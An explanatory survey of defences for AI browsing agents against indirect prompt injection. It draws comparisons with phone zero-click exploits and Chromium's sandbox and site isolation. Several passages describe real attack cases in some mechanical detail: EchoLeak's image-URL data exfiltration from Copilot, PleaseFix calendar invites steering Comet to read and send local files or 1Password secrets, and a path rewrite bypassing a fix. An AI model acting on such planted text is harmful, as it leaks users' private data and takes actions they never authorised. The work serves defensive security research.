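# Limiting what browsing agents can see and do on untrusted web pages

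## What is a browsing agent, and why is every page it reads a risk?

A browsing agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for a person. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as "find a decent pair of earbuds and order them", and the model opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and submits forms until it determines that the task is finished. A browser or browser extension with such an agent built in is called an agentic browser. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples of browsing agents Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Browser-Use, an open-source framework on which developers build their own.

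A browsing agent often works inside the user's own browser session, where the user has already signed in to a mailbox, a few shops and perhaps a bank. It is useful because it can do nearly anything there that the user could. But this access also creates an unusual security problem, because the model reads text written by strangers on web pages and can mistake it for instructions. Developers therefore have to decide how much of a page the agent should see and which actions it may take without asking. Restricting either can stop it from finishing legitimate tasks.

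### How the agent works

The agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, captures the current page and sends it to the model with the user's task and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with an action, such as clicking or typing text. The harness performs that action in the browser and captures the page again, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or needs the user. Because the model can act on the browser only through the harness, code in the harness can block an action the model chooses.

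Harnesses capture pages in two main ways. One is a text snapshot, built from the structure that browsers expose to screen readers for blind users. *Snapshots*, a page in the documentation for the widely used browser-automation tool Playwright, shows a snapshot as an indented list of headings, text boxes, checkboxes and links, each with a short reference such as "e10". The model ticks a checkbox by asking for a click on its reference. The references expire when the page changes, so most of Playwright's actions return a fresh snapshot.

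The other way is to use screenshots. In the process OpenAI describes for developers, the application sends the task, the model returns an ordered list of mouse and keyboard actions (for example, a click at certain pixel coordinates, then a typed word), and the application performs them and sends back a new screenshot. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short program, so that one step can contain loops and conditions.

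Snapshots are cheaper and more exact, while screenshots suit charts and pages whose meaning depends on layout. The choice matters less for security, because neither separates the page's content by who wrote it. Screenshots also capture whatever is on display. Anthropic warns users of its Chrome extension that opening the side panel lets Claude see anything visible in the active tab.

### A page with several authors

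Suppose an online shop has a page selling a pair of earbuds for £79. The shop's operator wrote the product name, the price and the label on the "Buy" button. A customer wrote the review further down, and an advertising company fills a frame at the side. The user has shopped here before, so the page also shows the last digits of a saved payment card, which a click or two would charge. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) both use examples much like this page. A person looking at the page knows roughly who wrote each part, but an agent reading a snapshot of it receives everything as lines in a single list.

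Zverev and colleagues distinguish three positions from which an attacker can write to an agent:

- The attacker may run an entire website, such as a phishing site.
- The attacker may post as an ordinary user on an honest site, in a review, a comment or a private message.
- The attacker may control a third-party frame embedded in an honest page, typically an advert.

The shop page is exposed to the second and third of these even if its operator is scrupulous, and a list of known bad sites would not protect anyone there. Villa and Tan point out that outside merchants write the listings on marketplaces, so even the product description may come from someone the operator cannot vouch for. "Untrusted content" therefore means anything on a page that the user or the site's operator cannot vouch for.

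*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades AI agents on seven dimensions of flexibility, including how much outside data an agent takes in, how sensitive its access is, and what it can do beyond producing text. More flexibility generally brings a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker's input can reach the system and affect what it does. An agent that reads the open web inside a signed-in browser is near the flexible end of these three dimensions. Anthropic similarly says of its own product that every page, embedded document and advert could carry an attack, and that an attacker who gains influence over the agent can take many different actions through the browser.

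### Text that the model takes for an instruction

The attack is usually called indirect prompt injection, a term Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly worried about users typing hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches documents or web pages for the model, an outsider can plant text where the application is likely to find it, without access to the victim's machine. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. Text on a web page could steer the chat sidebar even if the human reader couldn't see that text. They compared processing untrusted text with running untrusted code.

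On the shop page, the attack could be a review that praises the earbuds and then includes instructions for any AI reading it. In Villa and Tan's version, the instructions are to post a reply containing the user's card details.

A model can't reliably treat a review as just a review, because it receives instructions and reviews in a single stream of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Older software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the form's contents to the database through a separate channel, so that the database can never interpret them as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National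 Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no such channel. Developers can mark part of the stream as data and train the model to treat it that way, but the right wording may overcome that training.

Experiments support this. Chat models receive labels, such as "user" or "tool", that mark the source of each stretch of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes to measure which role a model's internal state associates with a piece of text. Text that imitated a trusted role was represented like text from that role, whatever its label. Attacks using forged passages in the style of the model's own reasoning succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, up from a baseline near zero. The degree of role confusion, measured before the model produced any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed. Training may well lower the 60% in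 later models. The finding about labels is more worrying, because labels are the obvious way to separate trusted from untrusted text.

Nobody has proved that reliably separating instructions from data is impossible. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation as an open research problem, with the qualification "if attainable".

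Even a filter that detected every command on a page might not protect an agent. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, planted a short note on a page that an agent had to read for its task. The note was phrased as an ordinary workflow remark and didn't mention ignoring the user, so a filter that looks for defiance of the user would have had little to flag. In one scenario, the user had asked only for a summary, but the agent also approved a stranger's access to the user's account. In the other, the user had asked for some setup work, and the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing data. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 undefended runs, with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note instead. In the runs where it went through, the agent mistook a stranger's remark for part of its task. The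 test site was built for the purpose and asked for no further confirmation, so these results don't estimate how often such notes work on real services.

Planted text can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. For example, a fake positive review may lead the agent to buy the wrong earbuds. Villa and Tan consider this a problem older than AI agents and leave it to the shop's moderators. Zverev and colleagues count false data as an attack when the agent relies on it to decide a browser action. Both positions are defensible, but a defence that looks complete by Villa and Tan's standard may miss attacks that Zverev and colleagues would count.

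### Whose authority the agent uses

A successful injection makes a chatbot that can only talk give a bad answer, but it can make an agent in a signed-in browser buy something. The browser attaches the user's login cookies to each request, so the shop's server receives a valid session and cannot detect that a sentence in a review prompted the click. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that saved passwords and autofill also let the agent take irreversible steps, such as payments and transfers, under the user's identity.

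Security engineers call this kind of power ambient authority. The agent has it because it runs in the user's session, whether or not the task requires it. An agent asked to compare earbud prices could also change the delivery address. Under the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security, the agent would have only the access its current task requires.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong. It describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare, where customers ran a compiler on a shared machine and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

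The compiler had legitimate permission to write to the directory, and it was also supposed to write where customers told it to. Hardy considered having it check the file names it received but rejected the idea because the directory held other sensitive files, new ones would be added, and some requests to write there would be legitimate. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it, so that customers could pass on only the access they already had.

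A browsing agent repeats the pattern. As Hossen puts it, the session supplies the authority and the page designates the action, and nothing checks one against the other when the agent acts. The agent presses the real button on the real page, so the request looks like any other from that user. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that engineers could repair Tymshare's compiler but can only limit the damage a confused model does.

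Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin (the scheme, host and port of a web address) from reading or changing another origin's content. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the rule is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. But an agent can read on one origin and act on another in its next step, carrying content between origins that the policy keeps separate. The policy also doesn't separate the review from the saved card on the shop page, because both come from the same origin. Zverev and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. If the agent trusts everything from the shop's address, a crafted review can trigger a purchase, but if it trusts nothing from there, the user must approve every consequential action.

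### Why a click is hard to regulate

Many AI agents use tools with a fixed purpose, such as "send email" or "read file". A company can attach a rule to "send email", such as allowing messages only to colleagues. A browsing agent's tools are mostly clicking, typing and navigating. Meng and colleagues note that the same click command may open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands. A rule that allows clicks at only one screen position would make no sense, because the next page puts something different there.

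Rules about which sites an agent may visit work little better when they apply to the agent's commands. In a preliminary experiment, Meng and colleagues barred an agent from navigating directly to a particular site, but it could still get there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

To judge what a click will do, a defence has to look at the surrounding page. On the shop page, the same command might complete the purchase, reply to the reviewer or open the advert, and the clues that distinguish these outcomes are mixed with text an attacker may have written. A defence that reads the page to work out a safe policy is therefore exposed to injection itself, which Villa and Tan call the web entanglement problem. Even a defence that isn't misled may be unable to predict the result, Zverev and colleagues point out, because scripts and the site's servers decide what happens after the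 click. Prediction is even harder when the model writes programs. Zverev and colleagues' design blocks all tools for running arbitrary code in the browser. OpenAI, by contrast, advises developers to prefer code for its newer model, but also tells them to isolate the environment and confirm consequential actions.

### Measuring protection and its price

Defences are either probabilistic or deterministic. A probabilistic defence depends on a model or classifier usually recognising or resisting an attack, such as training an agent to prefer its user's instructions or filtering pages for injected commands. A deterministic defence is a limit in ordinary code that holds whatever the model outputs. For instance, once the model has read a review, the harness might block it from pressing "Buy" without the user's approval. David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic defences, and to assume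 that an injection could do anything an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do.

Researchers judge a defence mainly by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal in a given test. The task completion rate, a proxy for usefulness, is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes. Each is of little use without the other, since an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero. The completion rate also needs to be compared with the same agent's rate without the defence. In Villa and Tan's tests, the agent finished only 29.9% of ordinary tasks with no defence at all, so a low rate for a protected agent may reflect the agent's own limits more than the effect of the defence.

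An attack success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported that 1.4% of attacks on its Chrome extension succeeded with the latest safeguards. The automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic called even a 1% rate a meaningful risk. If an attacker can make *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, that is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an attacker who keeps trying can be likely to succeed even when each attempt rarely works.

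A harsher method avoids estimating how well the model resists attacks. Zverev and colleagues assume a "Byzantine adversary", who chooses the model's output whenever text the adversary controls enters its input. At that point, the researchers' test software replaces the agent's decision with a fixed series of browser actions aimed at the attacker's goal, so whatever prevents the harm must lie outside the model. They could do this for 50 of their 56 attacks. The other six relied on false data, and the researchers could not script the model's response to it in advance, so they used the model's own responses.

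This worst-case test assumes that the model obeys every hostile sentence, however well it was trained, so it does not measure how often a real agent would be fooled by a real review. But a limit that passes the test should also hold against future attacks, provided that its other assumptions are sound, such as that the browser has no exploitable flaws and that the information about who wrote each part of the page is correct.

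## What do zero-click exploits teach about content handled without the user's choice?

Phone makers faced a version of this problem years before browsing agents existed. A phone accepts messages from almost anyone who knows its number and starts processing them before the owner looks at the screen. It unpacks attachments, builds previews and prepares a notification, and a flaw in any of that code may let an attacker into the phone. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no click or approval from the victim. Older attacks often arrived as a text message with a link, which a suspicious recipient could ignore.

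### How a message took over an iPhone

The best-documented zero-click exploit is FORCEDENTRY. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, found it while analysing a Saudi activist's phone. The phone was infected with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Citizen Lab believed the exploit had been in use since at least February 2021. Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September that year.

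Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, then worked out how the exploit operated. It got in through a feature that made animated GIFs in iMessage loop endlessly instead of playing once. To do this, the phone rewrote each incoming GIF soon after it arrived, well before showing the message. The code identified GIFs by file name, but the image library that opened the files detected the format from their contents, whatever they were named. As a result, anyone who could send an iMessage could reach more than 20 image decoders, some for obscure and complicated formats. NSO used this flaw by sending a PDF with a GIF's file name.

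The PDF contained an image in a compression format from the late 1990s that was popular in office scanners. A bug in the decoder let the attackers' data spill into memory outside the area meant for it. The format has no scripting language, but the attackers combined more than 70,000 of its drawing commands to build a small virtual computer, which ran the next stage of the attack. Beer and Groß (2022) found that this stage escaped the restrictions on the process using only logic bugs, in which code runs as its programmers wrote it but in a situation they hadn't foreseen. Supposedly passive data other than web text can therefore also end up controlling a machine.

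### Parsing in a sandbox

Apple had already tried to close this route. iOS 14, released the year before, introduced BlastDoor, a separate service that does almost all the parsing of untrusted data in iMessages. Groß (2021) spent about a week reverse-engineering BlastDoor and found that it runs in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts what a program can reach. It can open almost no files, contact no device drivers and make no outgoing network connections. A comment in Apple's configuration file describes the aim as "as close to compute-only as possible". BlastDoor takes in the raw message and returns a structured record, with separate fields for details such as the time and the text. Attackers who take over the parser still need another flaw to get out of the sandbox.

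Apple also slowed repeated attempts. If BlastDoor crashes, the system waits before restarting it, and the wait doubles with each further crash, up to about 20 minutes. Groß estimated that an attack relying on repeated crashes would now take between several hours and half a day instead of minutes.

FORCEDENTRY avoided BlastDoor because the code that made GIFs loop ran in another process. Apple responded by moving all GIF decoding into BlastDoor and limiting the formats that the other process could open. Attacks through images continued. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) examines a 2023 exploit chain that used malicious images inside message attachments to take over iPhones running the then-latest iOS, again without any action by the victim.

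### Lockdown Mode and its record

In 2022, Apple also introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for the few people whom sophisticated attackers might target personally. It restricts apps, websites and features to reduce the attack surface, according to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* lists restrictions that include blocking most message attachments other than images, disabling link previews, and turning off just-in-time JavaScript compilation, which speeds up web pages. Images are still allowed, presumably because few people would accept a messaging app that blocked them. Users can also exempt a website they trust.

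Lockdown Mode's public record is good. Apple told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode on. In MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*, Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, the head of Amnesty International's security lab, says he has seen no evidence of one either. MacRumors (2026) described an iPhone exploit kit, found on fake financial and cryptocurrency sites, that chooses an attack to suit each visitor's phone but stops if Lockdown Mode is on.

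This evidence is limited because investigators can count only the infections they detect, few people use the mode, and attackers with a valuable exploit may avoid hardened phones for fear of exposing it. The exploit kit's behaviour fits this caution as well as it fits the idea that the attack would have failed.

A possible counterexample appeared on 3 November 2026, when a hacking team named Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had apparently jailbroken (freed from Apple's restrictions) while Lockdown Mode was on. Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, called this the first confirmation that the mode can be bypassed. That seems premature, because *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reported that, as of 8 November, Calif had released no technical details and Apple had not responded. The same article passes on a warning that such videos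 are easy to fake. Even if the video is genuine, the attack was not zero-click, because the phone's user accepted a file over AirDrop.

### AI features that open the message first

While Lockdown Mode removes automatic processing, AI features have been adding it. Google Project Zero (2026) points out that features for searching and understanding messages often need to decode a message's media before the user opens it. Google Messages, for instance, automatically transcribes incoming audio attachments, which exposed audio decoders on most Android phones to files sent by strangers. The transcription feature creates this exposure by running an ordinary decoder on a file the user has not chosen to play, and no AI model has to be fooled.

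Project Zero built a complete zero-click attack on Google's Pixel 9 to find out how much this mattered. The attack needed two flaws. The first, in a Dolby audio decoder, gave control of the decoder's process. The second, in a driver, gave access from that process to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The last post of the series (Google Project Zero, 2026) reports that, after some weeks of preparation for each, the researchers found the first flaw in less than two days and the second in less than one. They estimate that exploiting the first took eight person-weeks and exploiting the second took three. The team was surprised at how little effort this required.

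Part of the explanation is that the Pixel 9 was not applying an Android policy that restricts which kernel functions the decoder may call. With the policy in force, the work would probably have taken at least another person-month.

An attacker could also keep sending the exploit until it worked. It depended on guessing part of a memory address, and the guess was right about once in 16 attempts, but the decoder restarted roughly three seconds after each crash. Apple's doubling delays defend against such repeated attempts.

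There was also little reason to expose the decoder. Android phones have no encoder for the Dolby formats, which mostly carry films and television, so a genuine voice message is very unlikely to use them. Project Zero recommends removing such rarely used decoders from automatic processing. Users would lose almost no functionality, far less than they lose with Lockdown Mode.

### EchoLeak

On the Pixel, a malicious file exploited a flaw in the software that decoded it. AI assistants have a different weakness, which is that they can decode a message correctly and still follow an attacker's instructions in it.

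EchoLeak was an early demonstration of a zero-click exploit in a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails, chats and documents. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, published it in June 2025. The attacker only had to send an email, which the recipient didn't need to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential material. Instructions in the email then led the model to put some of that material into the web address of an image. The user's browser fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the data out.

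The attack had to get past a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy on where images could come from. Aim Labs found a gap in each. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers had been affected.

### PleaseFix on Comet

Copilot leaked information in its answer, but an agentic browser can also fetch things. On 3 March 2026 Zenity (2026), which sells security products for AI agents, announced a family of vulnerabilities in agentic browsers called PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a technique for tricking people into carrying out malicious actions themselves, though in PleaseFix the agent carries them out.

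Zenity demonstrated two attacks on Perplexity's Comet. In the first, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with planted instructions. Once the user had asked Comet to accept the meeting, the attack ran without further interaction, according to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*. The agent browsed folders on the user's computer, opened sensitive files and sent their contents to the attacker, while the user got the expected reply about the meeting. In the second, a misled agent used its access to the password manager 1Password to steal stored passwords or take over the whole account. The attack did not require a flaw in 1Password, which traced the cause to how Perplexity's browser ran its agent.

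Perplexity needed two attempts to fix the local-file attack. Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025. The timeline in Khushal's forum copy of *PerplexedBrowser* shows that Perplexity acknowledged it on 4 December and issued a fix on 23 January 2026. The researchers got around that fix with a modified file path, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. In February Perplexity stopped the agent from independently opening "file://" addresses, which browsers use for files on the user's own computer. VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* reports that Zenity confirmed on 13 February, 114 days after its first report, that the attack no longer worked. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) reports that some exposure remained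 because of Comet's default settings, but that summary is AI-generated.

### Five browsers in August

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity showed PleaseFix attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* describes several of them:

- A malicious email led Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise accounts on other services, including Slack.
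- A link posted on social media led Atlas to send phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account.
- On Comet, Gemini and Edge, the researchers reached developer tools and internal services on the user's side, which could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

These demonstrations show that each browser was open to at least one attack, but not how likely an attack is to succeed against an ordinary user, since neither CTech nor Zenity's own account of the conference (2026) gives success rates.

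Zenity had told all five companies in advance. Some issued fixes, while others replied that the behaviour was intended. Neither account names the companies that gave that answer, although Perplexity had fixed at least the local-file attack.

A system can work as designed and still cause harm, as Hardy's compiler did when it overwrote Tymshare's billing records. The "intended" defence has some merit, because someone who asks an agent to deal with an email may well want it to read the message and then act in another account, and each step of such an attack uses a feature that works as designed. But calling the behaviour intended leaves the user with the risk, and a user who saw only the expected reply about a meeting would have had no reason to suspect anything.

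### What "zero-click" means for an agent

FORCEDENTRY compromised phones without their owners doing anything, whereas in the agent cases the user had asked for a routine task, such as accepting a meeting or answering a question about work. Zenity's announcement blurs this distinction by describing the user asking Comet to perform a task and then stating, in the next sentence, that the attack requires no user interaction.

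The "zero-click" label is still reasonable if it means that the victim made no mistake. Asking an agent to accept a meeting is normal, and a user who does so hasn't approved copying files. A warning to be careful about links would not have helped the Comet user or the Saudi activist.

A phone begins processing a message when it arrives, so the attacker chooses the moment. A calendar invitation sent to an agent's user does nothing until the user delegates a task that involves it, so the attacker has to wait for a task that may never come. Users can also protect themselves by doing such tasks by hand. For phone owners, Beer and Groß wrote, the only way to prevent exploitation by a zero-click attack was not to use the device. An agent that checked the calendar on a schedule would be in much the same position as the phone.

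### Chains of modest permissions

Google initially rated both Pixel flaws as only moderate, while Samsung rated the decoder flaw critical. The decoder flaw seemed limited because the decoder ran in a restricted process, and the driver flaw because an attacker would first need to be inside a process that could reach the driver. Each of Google's ratings relied on a barrier that the other flaw removed, and together the flaws gave a stranger control of the phone. Project Zero considers underrating flaws this way a common failure and argues that vendors have to give priority to at least one flaw in any such chain.

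An agent's permissions can combine in the same way. On Comet, reading a calendar, opening the user's own files and visiting a web address all seem reasonable on their own. Reviewing these permissions individually would miss that an agent with all three can copy private files to a stranger.

An attack chain can also involve more than one product. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, Atlas prepared an Amazon purchase for delivery to the attacker's address and used a different AI assistant to complete it. A limit on what Atlas could buy might not have applied to the other assistant.

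Defenders can stop an exploit chain by breaking one link, ideally one that many attacks share. Project Zero's later chain against the Pixel 10 reused the Dolby flaw and paired it with a flaw in a different driver, according to VPNCentral's *Google Project Zero details zero-click exploit chain for Pixel 10 devices*. Repairing the Dolby decoder therefore broke both chains. PleaseFix attacks also share a first link, in which the model takes a stranger's text as part of its task. Nobody has a comparable repair for that link, so defenders have to block what comes after it, and an agent with many permissions gives attackers many possible next steps.

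### Removing a capability or filtering what comes in

Comet's first fix failed when the researchers wrote a file path differently, which suggests that it recognised some forms of a forbidden request and missed others. The second fix removed the agent's ability to open local file addresses by itself, however the request was worded. Similarly, Apple's check on the ".gif" ending failed because a file's name doesn't guarantee its contents, and Apple eventually took the whole GIF operation out of the exposed process.

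Both of Comet's fixes may well have been deterministic, since a rule about file paths is ordinary code. A limit in code can still fail if it relies on an incomplete list of bad cases, so removing the capability leaves less room for error.

However, removing a capability only stops attacks that depend on it. The developer tools and internal services that Zenity reached in August are a separate route from the browser to the user's machine, and blocking file addresses might not close it. CTech also lists the calendar attack on local files among the August demonstrations. This appears to be the attack from March, and the article doesn't say whether it was run against the repaired browser. So the main evidence that the hard block has lasted is Zenity's check in February.

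### Where the comparison with phones breaks down

A parser bug is in a specific place in the code, and fixing it stops that particular attack. The BLASTPASS exploit used a flaw in WebP, an image library that Chrome also uses. Apple reported the flaw on 6 September 2023, and the library's developers posted a first fix the next day. In November 2026 the security firm Sekoia described hacked websites that attacked visitors' phones automatically. According to Sekoia's account, summarised in *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android*, vendors had already fixed every flaw involved, and phones with the latest software were safe.

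The Pixel 9 received its fix for the Dolby flaw 193 days after Project Zero reported it, considerably longer than Perplexity took to fix the local-file problem. More importantly, the two repairs achieve different things. Perplexity's update blocked one thing that a misled agent could do, but the next invitation could still mislead the agent.

BlastDoor protects the phone from malformed data, but it passes on a well-formed sentence exactly as the sender wrote it. A planted instruction is a well-formed sentence, so parsing it safely doesn't help if the model then acts on it, and acting on text is much of what people want from an agent. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said PleaseFix was "not a bug" but "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the programmer and writer Simon Willison had reached a similar one in 2025. He strongly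 expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to prove fatally flawed unless developers could separate trusted instructions from untrusted content.

Phone security doesn't depend on perfect parsers either. Project Zero observes that the developers with the strongest security tend to treat all outside software as already compromised and work to limit the damage. The same approach makes sense for agents, but it takes away more of their usefulness. BlastDoor needs almost no access to files or the network because it only has to produce a record of the message. A browsing agent confined that tightly couldn't accept a meeting. On the other hand, an attacker who takes over the agent gains only the powers its developer gave it, whereas the Pixel attackers gained control of the kernel.

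The two kinds of attack also differ in how much effort they take, which affects who needs protection. Beer and Groß considered FORCEDENTRY one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen, and NSO's customers used Pegasus against selected people, so Apple can reasonably offer Lockdown Mode as an option for a small minority. Planted text needs no comparable engineering, and a single review on a shop page can target any agent that reads it. An optional setting would leave most users of agentic browsers exposed, much as Pixel owners who haven't opted into Google's Advanced Protection go without the memory protection that their phones' hardware supports. The important restrictions on agents would therefore have to be on by default, and mild enough for ordinary users to leave on.

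## How did browsers learn to contain hostile pages, and what carries over?

Web browsers already have restrictions of this kind. Chrome runs every page in a sandbox and, on desktop computers, keeps pages from different sites in separate processes. Most Chrome users have never heard of either measure. Google added site separation about ten years after the sandbox, because the sandbox left a gap that became more dangerous as people kept more of their private information on websites.

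### Rendering pages in a sandbox

In 2008 most browsers ran as a single program with all the user's privileges. A flaw anywhere in that program, such as in its image decoder, could let a malicious page install software or read the user's files. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis described how Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, divides the work between two parts. A rendering engine parses pages, decodes images and runs scripts. A more privileged part, now known as the browser process, handles files, cookies, saved passwords and the network. The rendering engine runs in a sandbox and must go through the browser process for anything outside it.

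Chromium's designers assumed an attacker who owns a web domain, can attract visitors, and knows an unpatched flaw that lets a page run arbitrary code. They priced the domain at about $5, and in an earlier study they had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. Although this attacker can still take over the rendering engine, Chromium's architecture aims to stop them from then installing malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or stealing files.

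The designers applied this assumption even to site icons. The browser process downloads an icon but leaves the decoding to a rendering engine, which returns a plain grid of pixels. A malicious image therefore never reaches a decoder with the browser process's privileges.

Barth and colleagues checked the design against a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (about 70%) would have been inside the sandbox. Another 11 would have been in the browser process. More sandboxing would not have helped with eight of those, because they came from passing badly checked requests to the operating system, a failure similar to that of Hardy's compiler.

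The architecture did not protect one website from another. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could read the cookies for every site and all the passwords stored in the browser, as Barth and colleagues acknowledged. Stricter research designs separated sites, but they broke existing web pages, so few people would use them.

### A process for each site

Ten years later, pages from different sites still often shared a process. An attacker's page could bring another site into the same process by embedding that site in a frame. Only the same-origin policy then kept the two apart, and its checks ran inside the shared process.

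*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes two kinds of attacker who can defeat those checks. The first exploits a browser bug to take over the page's process, and can then read everything in its memory and send false requests to the browser process. The second can only read memory but needs no browser bug. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack disclosed in 2018, exploit processors that save time by running instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Researchers showed that JavaScript on an ordinary page could use this to read other data in the same process. Google had started work on site isolation to defend against the first kind of attacker, and Spectre made that work urgent.

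Browser makers tried other remedies too. They made timers less precise, since the attacks depend on timing, but attackers had ways around that. They also changed how browsers compile JavaScript, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and still could not cover every variant. Site isolation instead assumes that a page can read everything in its own process, and keeps other sites' data out of it:

1. The browser process works out a page's site from its address and locks the page's process to that site. A "site" here is the scheme plus the registered domain, so two subdomains of example.com count as one site.
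2. A frame from another site gets a process of its own. Each process draws only its own frames, and a separate process assembles the picture, so a page can't read its neighbour's pixels.
3. Pages may legitimately load images and scripts from other sites, and a hostile page could abuse this by requesting, say, a bank's data file as if it were an image. A filter called Cross-Origin Read Blocking therefore stops HTML, XML and JSON files from other sites before they enter the process.
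4. The browser process checks each request for cookies, passwords or stored data against the lock. It can shut down a process that asks for another site's data, since a healthy one would never do so.

The change took about 350 contributors five years and touched some 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues measured its effect on performance among ordinary Chrome users over two weeks in October 2018. The number of page processes rose by roughly half, but each was smaller, so total memory use rose by only 9–13%. The time before a page first showed any content rose by at most 2.25%. Delays after pressing the back or forward button rose more, by up to 28%.

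In return, site isolation blocks a whole class of attack, within limits. Between 2014 and 2018, Chrome received reports of 94 bugs of this class. In the six months after the launch, it received two reports of pages bypassing the same-origin policy, down from nine in the six months before. Google could also remove the compiler changes and restore the precise timers, so developers got back some speed and features that the earlier remedies had taken away.

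Browsers still had to keep existing websites working, which limited the protection. Websites often mislabel their files, and a filter that relied on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses. The actual filter also inspects the start of each file and lets it through when the type is unclear, so it blocks less than 1% of responses but leaves some sensitive files exposed. Images and media from other sites get no protection. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* states that desktop Chrome isolates all sites from version 67 on, whereas Android, from version 77, isolates only sites that users log into. Mozilla started rolling out its own version of site isolation for Firefox in 2021, also because of Spectre, as The Hacker News (2021) reported.

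### The rule of 2

Chromium's developers apply similar reasoning to new features. Under *The Rule Of 2*, a feature should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C++, a programmer's mistake can let input overwrite parts of memory. The security team will generally not approve a feature that has all three.

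A developer can comply with the rule by writing the code in a safer language such as Rust, by running it in a sandbox, or by accepting data only from a source whose identity the browser can verify cryptographically. The developer can also convert a complicated format into a simple one inside a sandbox and pass on only the result, as Chromium does with site icons. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and notes that it closely resembles his own warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

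The rule has drawbacks, and Google doesn't fully follow it. The network code is a large C++ component that handles data from anyone on the internet, and Chromium's developers place it in what they call "the doom zone". Running a separate network process for each site would make a break-in much less serious, but it would multiply the number of processes. The developers also acknowledge that the rule is keeping some features from shipping.

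A browsing agent has untrustworthy input and high privilege. The model takes the place of the unsafe language, but nobody has a safe replacement for it. Even if a developer rewrote the entire harness in Rust, the model might still obey instructions in a review. The remaining options are to reduce the untrusted input or the privilege. Meta has since published a version of the rule for agents.

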